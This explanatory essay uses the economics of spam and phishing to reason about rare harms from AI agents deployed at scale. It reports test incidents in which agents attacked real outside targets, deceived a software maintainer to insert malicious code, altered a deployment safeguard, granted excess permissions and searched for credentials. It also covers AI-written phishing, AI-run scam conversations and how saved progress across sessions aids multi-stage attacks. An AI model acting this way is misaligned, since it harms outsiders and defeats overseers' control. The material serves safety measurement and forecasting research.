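In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam works by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Storm's central servers sent orders through intermediate machines to the computers that sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of these intermediate machines and changed the web links in the orders passing through them. The changed links led to a harmless copy of the spammers' website, where the researchers could count visits and attempted purchases without sending any spam themselves.

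They followed the largest campaign, which advertised an online pharmacy, for 26 days.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88. The copied site showed an error message at checkout, so some of these customers might never have paid.

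A million emails therefore brought in $7.86, and the spammer probably kept about half of that. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost nearly $80, about 20 times the spammer's share. Since the campaign went on anyway, Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves and had few expenses beyond paying the programmers who maintained the network. The researchers' machines handled only about 1.5% of Storm's activity. If the rest of the network did equally well, the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day.

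Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and two others they measured had very different results. The emails in those two campaigns invited people to download a program, supposedly to view an electronic postcard. The program ran on 541 computers after more than 120 million emails, or about one computer for every 230,000 emails. Per email, these campaigns succeeded more than 50 times as often as the pharmacy advertisement.

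### Why some scammers write implausible letters

A pharmacy customer only has to place an order, but many frauds require a long correspondence before the victim pays. In one well-known type of letter, scammers offer a share of a stolen fortune in Nigeria, even though almost everyone has heard of Nigerian scams. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012).

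Scammers spend most of their effort on people who reply, according to *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat. Anyone who replies, becomes suspicious and drops out has wasted the scammer's time. An absurd story puts most of these people off before they reply, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

Suppose a scammer can send either a plausible letter or an absurd one to a million people at almost no cost, and each victim pays $1,000.

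| | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 6 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to follow up | −$10,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to follow up | $9,000 | $5,950 |

When follow-up costs $20, the plausible letter loses money because 990 of the 1,000 correspondents never pay. The absurd letter brings in four fewer victims but avoids nearly all of those wasted conversations. Once follow-up costs less than about $4.20, the plausible letter earns more, and the scammer deceives ten people instead of six. Under the break-even rule, a correspondent is worth pursuing at $20 only if his chance of paying is above 2%. At $1, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so the scammer can profitably pursue much more cautious people.

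Herley also shows that when victims are rarer, the share of them that a scammer can profitably attack falls sharply. If people willing to pay were ten times rarer in the example, the absurd letter would bring in $600 on average and cost about $900 to follow up. The scammer would have to give up or write an even more absurd letter, which would put off more of the remaining victims. If each follow-up cost only $1, the same letter would still make him about $550.

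### Why most people are rarely harmed

Security specialists often say that a system is only as safe as its weakest point. Most people have a weak point, such as a guessable password, yet most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley offer an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit overall, after covering the cost of the attacks that fail. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it would earn.

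Suppose it costs $1 to find each name, and one name in 10,000 opens an account containing $2,000. A million names would cost $1 million and bring in $200,000. If software could find each name for three cents, the search would cost $30,000 and the attack would make a profit of $170,000 at the same success rate. A low success rate protects people only while each attempt costs more than it brings in on average, and language models make this kind of research much cheaper.

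### Filters and banks

Each failed email cost spammers so little that failures barely limited spam. Spammers had more trouble getting past filters and getting paid.

Kanich and colleagues added their own email accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see which emails would arrive. About one pharmacy email in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. At Gmail's rate, only about 24,000 of the campaign's emails would have reached an inbox, too few to explain 10,522 visits, so most of the visitors probably used mail services with weaker filters.

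Mail services also shared lists of computers that had sent spam, and 81% of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such list. Half of those added during the study were listed within an hour and a half. Storm could keep sending spam because it had so many computers, with more than 75,000 connecting to the researchers' eight machines alone. Spammers had also responded to earlier filters by varying the wording of each email and sending even more of them.

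Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for where the spam business would be easiest to disrupt. They studied three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites, according to Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that they found three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in spam. The Azerbaijani bank alone handled over 60% of the researchers' purchases.

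A spammer can replace a blocked computer in minutes, but changing banks is slow and expensive. The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to known spammers' bank accounts. This could hurt spammers even if it only raised their costs. Savage (2013), a member of the team, put one spam sales programme's profit at 16.3% of revenue, so a rise in costs of about a fifth would wipe it out.

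The evidence is stronger for filters than for payment controls, because Levchenko and colleagues found the payment bottleneck but did not test the effect of blocking it. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

### Cheaper messages

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a link, giving up a password or installing a harmful program. Spear phishing emails are personalised, and researching each target used to make them too expensive to send to thousands of people. Several studies have sent people test emails and counted the clicks to measure how well language models do this work.

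In the earliest of these studies, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and others tested emails by GPT-4 on 112 people. The emails got more clicks than ordinary phishing emails, but far fewer than emails that people had designed using psychological techniques. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested a system that researched each target before writing, and it did as well as human experts. These results date from 2024 or earlier, because an earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), gives the same click rates.

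Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of personalised emails, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. For staff with public information online, language models searched the web for each person's address, then wrote a short profile and an email to match. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 other emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

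| Study | People | Ordinary phishing | Written by AI | Written by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54%, personalised | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | about 4% | 10%, personalised | 24% |

The tie between AI and human experts in the second study is weak evidence that they are equally good. Each group had only about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 70%. In the much larger German study, the human expert did more than twice as well as the AI. But Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that ran on their own computer, and they had warned the staff to expect phishing. Stronger models and unsuspecting targets would probably produce more clicks.

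Comparing rates across studies is risky because people's responses depend heavily on what the email is about. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment, conducted without a language model, in which 13.3% of 7,225 students clicked on average, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, personalising emails raised the click rate by about 70% among similar staff. About 10% of staff clicked on personalised emails, compared with around 6% of the roughly 600 staff who had public information about them but received generic emails. This comparison rests on only about 35 clicks on the generic emails. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, from about 4% to 10%, but most of their generic emails went to staff without public information, who seem to click less.

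More information about a target did not make the emails more effective. About 12% of staff with little or moderate public information about them clicked, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. The models tended to paraphrase and drift off the subject when given a long profile, but stuck to the few facts they had when given a short one.

The main change is in cost. Producing 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or three cents each, including the web searches. The emails the university sent drew 330 clicks. At his click rate, the human expert would have needed about 1,360 emails to get as many, and writing them would have taken him 160 hours. The lower cost matters most to an attacker with a limited list of targets, such as the staff of one organisation, because a spammer with hundreds of millions of addresses can also get more clicks by sending more emails.

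The study provides less evidence on whether such emails would get past filters, because the university set its spam filter to let them through. In a separate test, the filter and the university's other defences flagged only one of 3,949 emails. However, the researchers note that a filter could have recognised the campaign by its repeated sender names. A large campaign gives defenders more examples to learn from, even if every email has different wording.

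Clicks are also only the first step. In the Storm study, about one visitor in 12 to the postcard sites ran the program, and only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy anything. If language models draw in more people who then drop out, a fraud that requires a long correspondence may gain little from cheaper emails.

### Cheaper conversations

For such a fraud, the cost of following up matters more than the cost of the first message. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). In these scams, people befriend or court targets online for weeks and then persuade them to invest in fake cryptocurrency schemes. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked on such scams, most of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to take part.

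The interviews fit Herley's account closely. Workers ask early about a person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems unlikely to pay, because building trust takes a lot of labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact or kept up conversations. The other 13% handled the final step of taking the money, as well as management, money laundering and technical work. Gressel and colleagues report that scam organisations already use language models widely, including for translation.

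To test whether a model could take over the conversations, the experiment had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a human and an AI agent, both of whom they believed were human. The volunteers trusted the agent more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. The experiment was small and tested only how well the agent built trust, so it doesn't show that the volunteers would have handed over their savings.

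In the example of the two letters, follow-up at $20 per reply made the plausible letter unprofitable. If conversation work accounted for 87% of that cost and AI did it for almost nothing, the cost would fall to $2.60 and the plausible letter would become the better choice. Real savings would probably be smaller, because forced labour is already cheap, running the models costs something, and more victims ready to pay would mean more work for the senior staff who take their money. Even so, cheaper messages let scammers reach more people, and cheaper conversations also let them pursue people who used to be too sceptical to be worth the effort.

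### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

The economics of spam apply to AI agents when the targets are many and separate, each success has value on its own, and failures cost little. Xiao and colleagues' search for flaws in thousands of smart contracts meets all these conditions. The agents could also learn which targets were worth attacking by testing a theft on a simulated copy, much as a scammer learns from replies.

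The comparison fails when an attacker needs one particular target, because an average success rate may not apply to that target. Sending one person 12.4 million pharmacy emails would probably not produce a sale.

An attacker targeting an organisation can try many people, and one stolen account may be enough to get in. If each of 50 employees independently had a 4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one would click is 87%. If each had a 10% chance, it is 99.5%. Defenders therefore gain little from lowering the click rate unless they can get it very low. BIFOLD, the research institute where some of the German researchers work, advises organisations to assume that attackers will take over some accounts and to limit the damage those accounts can be used to do.

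Spam is a poor guide to what happens after that first step. When a spammer makes 28 sales to strangers in different countries, each sale earns money regardless of the others. If an attacker has to deceive three particular people in the same company, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling for it, the chance of deceiving all three is only 1 in 1,000. With the same 10% chance per person, an attacker who needed to deceive any three people out of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed.

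Like the break-even rule, Florêncio and Herley's argument does little to predict what attackers will do if they don't need a profit, as might be true of saboteurs or misaligned agents. Such attackers could also ignore controls on payments. Storm's postcard emails brought in no money directly and needed no bank, because their purpose was to take over more computers. Filters and limits on what a stolen account can do would still work against such attackers, because these defenses don't depend on what the attacker wants.

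## Rare behaviour across millions of sessions

Wide deployment of an AI agent can do harm even when nobody intends it, because an unusual combination of instructions, files and web pages may lead the agent to delete data or use a password without permission. A spammer, by contrast, sends hundreds of millions of emails because he wants a few of them to work.

### Counting events

When an agent repeatedly attempts one task, the chance of at least one success levels off as it nears 100%, but in deployment the number of events keeps growing with use. If a share r of sessions contains some event, N sessions contain N × r events on average. An event that happens in one in a million sessions happens about 1,000 times in a billion sessions.

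Unlike the formula for repeated attempts, this calculation doesn't require a selector or independent events. Correlation changes how the events cluster but not their average number. With an average of 1,000 independent events, the actual number would nearly always fall between about 940 and 1,060. If the events shared a trigger, such as a change to a website that many agents visit, most of them might happen in one afternoon after months without any.

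A small average is less useful for predicting what will happen on any one day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That averages one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, so roughly one day in three would have none. The paper overstates this chance by treating it as almost certain.

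### What a clean test can rule out

The arithmetic is easy once somebody knows the rate, but developers usually have to judge it from tests in which the event never happened. Suppose the true rate is r and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance that none of them contains the event is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A clean result in n tests is therefore reasonably compatible with any rate up to about

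3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common a behaviour could be when it never appears in testing. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 events in a million sessions.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible rate | Events in a million sessions | Events in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3 million |
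| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a developer who wants to rule out rates above one in a million needs three million tests in which the behaviour never appears. That would cost about $3.7 million at the $1.22 per run that Xiao and colleagues paid to search smart contracts. The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. A developer who runs the same prompt a thousand times learns little about how the agent will respond to the other prompts users write.

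### Forecasting the worst queries

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. Two queries may both get safe answers in the test even if one would get a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a query's chance of getting a harmful answer its elicitation probability, and uses it to forecast failures that have not happened yet. The paper estimates this probability by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a particular sentence, by calculating how likely the model is to write it.

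The worst query in a large set is usually worse than the worst query in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces the behaviour) tends to rise in a regular way with the number of queries, as in this invented example.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
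| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros halves with each tenfold increase in queries, from eight to four to two to one. Someone who had tested only 1,000 queries could work out the last two rows from the pattern in the first two.

To do this with real data, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

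log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, the worst query's score should be about the level that one query in n exceeds, so S(ψ) is 1/n and the forecast score is −(log n + b)/a. Because a is negative, the forecast rises with n. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the readings to predict how cold it is further down.

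The same line gives the chance that at least one query in a deployment gets a harmful answer. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to get one, because small chances add up over many queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one sentence or keyword that would suggest a harmful answer. This takes little compute, but it is only a stand-in for the probability of useful instructions. For misalignment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere.

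Of the misuse forecasts that predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% did, and the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. On the multiple-choice questions, the average error was five percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. But it was 14 points when none of the instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

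The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, since that means extending the same line only a little further, but nobody can check such a forecast before release. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the later ones, but users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their queries when the old ones fail.

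### Failures of a kind the test never met

The forecast can go wrong even if the mix of queries stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. Developers who tested a million prompts would probably not find such a prompt, but users who sent ten billion would send about a hundred of them. If the model's behaviour on common prompts is unrelated to its behaviour on the rare ones, no forecast based on common prompts can predict the failures.

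An agent could have the same problem. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves an old type of database, and the agent wipes it 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 90% chance of never including this type of database. A million sessions would include it about 100 times, and the agent would wipe it in about ten of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out that, with the usual way of fitting the line to ten scores, chance alone makes the forecast too high on average. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which analyses the same forecast, describes this as the direction that favours safety. Leaving a rare kind of dangerous input out of the test biases the forecast downward. Schwarzer and Niekum add that an overestimate is not a reliable safety margin, because its size varies with the model and the test.

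The forecast was also tested on toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots, with each message scored by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested.

Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it. In two small experiments, one with a model keeping a password secret and one with an agent avoiding traps on a grid, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of about 60 and 14 and lowered the worst risks. However, when they left out a constraint that stops training from making the model riskier, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

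### Measuring a rate with fewer samples

Other researchers have looked for ways to measure the low rates themselves with less computation. Counting is slow because a harmful answer may appear only once in thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer.

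To estimate the rate of rare harmful answers from fewer samples, researchers alter the model's internal activity to produce a less safe version that gives such answers often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's rate is then about one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers from the original model.

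Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but blend it with the original in stages. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to estimate how often the original would. On one small model, this method identified the requests the model would occasionally comply with about as well as counting how often it complied, using up to 30 times fewer samples.

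Both methods require access to the model's internals, and both studies measured written answers rather than long sessions with tools. A rate for one query may not hold for a paraphrase, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. An agent's behaviour also depends on the files and websites it encounters, so there are many more situations to measure.

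### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

Some behaviour is common enough in tests to count directly. In July 2026, AISI ran a computer security challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer.

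Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to about 7% for the group. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

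The conditions made such actions more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to finish within the rules. OpenAI points out in its own account that AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

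In a later AISI test, clearer instructions sharply reduced attacks on outside targets. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated version of such a challenge, with other language models standing in for the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

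Astra may have attacked partly because it suspected the targets were fake. OpenAI notes that this would make the results weaker evidence of how it would behave toward real targets, though models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they acted.

AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden step towards the goal as cheating, so its cheating figures cover more than attacks on outsiders. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its security tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

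### Closer to ordinary use

None of these rates can be multiplied by the number of ordinary sessions to estimate how many will involve misbehaviour. Testers choose hard tasks, remove safeguards and look for trouble, whereas most users ask for something the agent can do by permitted means. Ordinary use could also be worse than a test in some respects, because it includes situations that no tester thought of and gives agents access to real accounts.

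OpenAI has published figures from a test that is closer to everyday work. It took 54,218 past internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. A language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring system then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

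| Test | Model | Runs with unsanctioned or seriously unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, real internet, filters off | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI, real internet, filters off | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| AISI, simulated, internet not mentioned in the rules | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| AISI, simulated, internet ruled out more explicitly | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 of 54,218 (0.135%) |
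| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 54,218 (0.063%) |

At these rates, Astra would receive about 630 serious flags in a million such tasks, and Sol about 1,350. Neither model received a severity 4 flag, which marks actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with up to 55 severity 4 flags per million tasks.

Which model looks safer can depend on which behaviour the monitor counts. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the replayed tasks, but the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials.

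OpenAI's replay may not reflect public use, because its staff may use Codex differently. Each model wrote only the last turn, so the test would miss trouble that builds up over a long session. The monitor can also make mistakes. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, and that awareness might make it behave better.

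### Events and harm

The replay also shows why the number of events is a poor measure of harm. Astra received flags of severity 1 or 2 in 13.6% of the tasks, more than 200 times as often as flags of severity 3. A count of all flags would therefore mostly reflect minor misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or success.

Total harm is the number of events multiplied by the average harm per event, and a few events can dominate that average. Suppose the 1,000 events in a billion sessions divide as follows, where a privileged setting is one in which the agent has access to something important, such as a payment system or a company's security controls.

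| Kind of event | Number | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mistakes that users undo | 900 | $10 | $9,000 |
| Lost work or data | 95 | $1,000 | $95,000 |
| Events in privileged settings | 5 | $1 million | $5 million |

The five events in the last row cause 98% of the loss. Halving the number of small mistakes would save $4,500, while preventing one event in a privileged setting would save $1 million. The loss is also much harder to predict than the number of events. If the events are independent, a second billion sessions would again produce close to 1,000 events, but the number in privileged settings could plausibly be as low as one or as high as ten.

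Tests drawn from ordinary use provide little evidence about these cases. If one session in 200 takes place in a privileged setting, 1,000 random tests include only about five of them. Five tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% in that setting.

Harm also depends on whether somebody stops the action in time. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions in its test. The maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations found cases from July in which models tried to compromise outside systems, and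 that some of the attempts succeeded.

The harm an act does can depend on where it happens. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra changed a safeguard that controlled which code could go live. That might waste an evening's work on a hobby website, but it could interrupt patient care at a hospital. In another replayed task, a user asked for a helper that would check code every hour, and Astra gave it broader permissions than the job required. Even if nothing went wrong in that session, the permissions would remain afterwards, and a later session might use them.

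## Whether successes in separate sessions add up

A permission that remains in force after a session ends can help a later session finish what the earlier one began. Only some kinds of harm need this continuity between sessions.

### Additive, threshold and sequential harm

Harm is additive when each event adds a little to the total independently of the others. A wrong refund costs a shop the same amount whether it is the only one that day or one of a thousand. For this kind of harm, successes in separate sessions add up in full, even if nobody coordinates them.

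Threshold harm occurs only when enough events happen together. Suppose a power grid with 100 stations fails only if five or more stop at once, and an attack on a station succeeds 1% of the time. If agents attack all the stations at once and the attacks are independent, one station stops on average and the chance of a blackout is about 0.3%. If all the stations share one unknown success rate, which varies as in the earlier Beta example, the chance rises to about 7%, because successes then tend to happen together.

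Attacks at different times rarely reach the threshold unless their effects last. Ten successful attacks a year keep an average of 0.03 stations out of action if each station restarts after a day, but five if repairs take six months. An attacker can also save up successes. If he takes over one computer a day and nobody finds out, he has 365 after a year and can use them all at once.

Some harms happen in stages, each of which builds on the one before. A thief may need a password to enter a company's network and network access to reach its payment system. If a hundred sessions each steal a password and then end, the company still has its money unless a later session can use one of the passwords.

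### Fresh starts and kept progress

Suppose a plan has five stages, and an agent has an independent 10% chance of completing each one. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, each attempt at the plan has a 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, chance of succeeding, so the agent needs 100,000 attempts on average. If it keeps each finished stage and repeats only the one it failed, it needs an average of ten attempts per stage, or 50 stage attempts in total.

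Each of those 50 attempts covers only one stage, while an attempt at the whole plan can cover several. But nine in ten attempts at the whole plan fail at the first stage, so 100,000 of them contain only about 111,000 stage attempts. Keeping progress still cuts the number of stage attempts by a factor of about 2,200.

| Chance of completing each stage | Stage attempts needed, starting afresh after each failure | Stage attempts needed, keeping finished stages |
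|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111,110 | 50 |
| 50% | 62 | 10 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Saving work does little for a reliable agent, but an unreliable one may have no realistic chance without it. Even one save point helps a lot. An agent with a 10% chance of succeeding at each stage needs about 1,200 stage attempts if it can save its work only after the third stage.

Defenders can erase an agent's saved progress by changing passwords or rebuilding machines. Suppose they notice one in ten of the agent's failures and each time undo every stage it has finished, but the agent can start again. It now needs about 260 stage attempts to finish. If they notice half of its failures, it needs about 11,000.

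The agent must also know when it has finished a stage. Suppose it has a 10% chance of completing a stage on each attempt and trusts its own reports of success. If those reports were as unreliable as the ones Zeng and colleagues studied, only 13% of the stages it accepted as finished would actually be finished. All five stages would be sound in about one in 22,000 of the plans it considered complete. The figure of 50 stage attempts therefore assumes an accurate check at every stage, which break-ins often provide.

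### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. If the agent completes tasks of length h half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

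The length h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and the agent completes a task ten half-lives long on average once in 1,024 tries.

Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. His model therefore describes an agent that starts over after a failure. If the same agent could save its work after each half-life, a task ten half-lives long would become ten pieces, each with a 50% chance of success. The agent would then finish after about 20 attempts at single pieces.

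He compared the model with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, while METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%. The model fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, and from that the model predicts that they would complete 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%.

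In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which can be written as

2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer a task runs. Every AI model in the analysis had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. The difference is large for long tasks.

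| Curve | Success on a task a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | Success on a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's half-life model | 93% | 1 in 1,024 |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 84% | 1 in 16 |
| METR's type of curve, matched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons | 91% | 1 in 11 |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but they differ greatly for very short and very long tasks, where there is little data. Ord calls the horizons for 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

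The falling rate also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate on each task is constant. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all of them is about 2.6 hours, and it completes about one in 12 of the tasks that are ten times as long, at 26 hours. At that length, it completes about one in six of the easier tasks and one in 67 million of the harder ones.

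Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If it rises during a task, the two-hour run should succeed less often than that. None of Zhao's main tests on METR's data showed a falling failure rate. For the five most capable models in METR's earlier set of results, the tests suggested a rising one. The results were less clear in the later set, and the effect disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed by having people do them.

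These results rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. For example, they assume that runs of the same task share no cause of failure except the task's difficulty. A rising failure rate could also mean that tasks which take people longer are harder per minute for AI, even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works.

Experiments that vary a task's length directly avoid some of these problems. Mittal (*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, 2026) gave nine older models artificial tasks of different lengths. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, it projects 42% success over eight steps from an average accuracy of 61% per step, but its formula gives 2%.

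The effect of task length also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on tasks that would take people from a few minutes to over two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, a score that gave partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The half-life model therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for a chain of steps with no way to recover from mistakes, but the figure of 1 in 1,024 is not a forecast for long tasks in general.

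### What a model keeps between sessions

An agent can keep finished stages only if something other than the language model stores them, because using a model leaves its weights unchanged. During a session, the model works from its context, the text that the surrounding software supplies. This includes the user's instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier output. The software may save this text when the session ends, but the model can use it in a new session only if the software supplies it again. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

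The context also has a maximum length, so a long job can run into the same problem before it ends. *Long-running Agents*, a blog post for software developers, notes that even a million-token context fills up, and that models get worse well before it does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit, so the company's engineers added context resets to the software that runs the agent. After a reset, the agent can continue earlier work only if it has a record of it.

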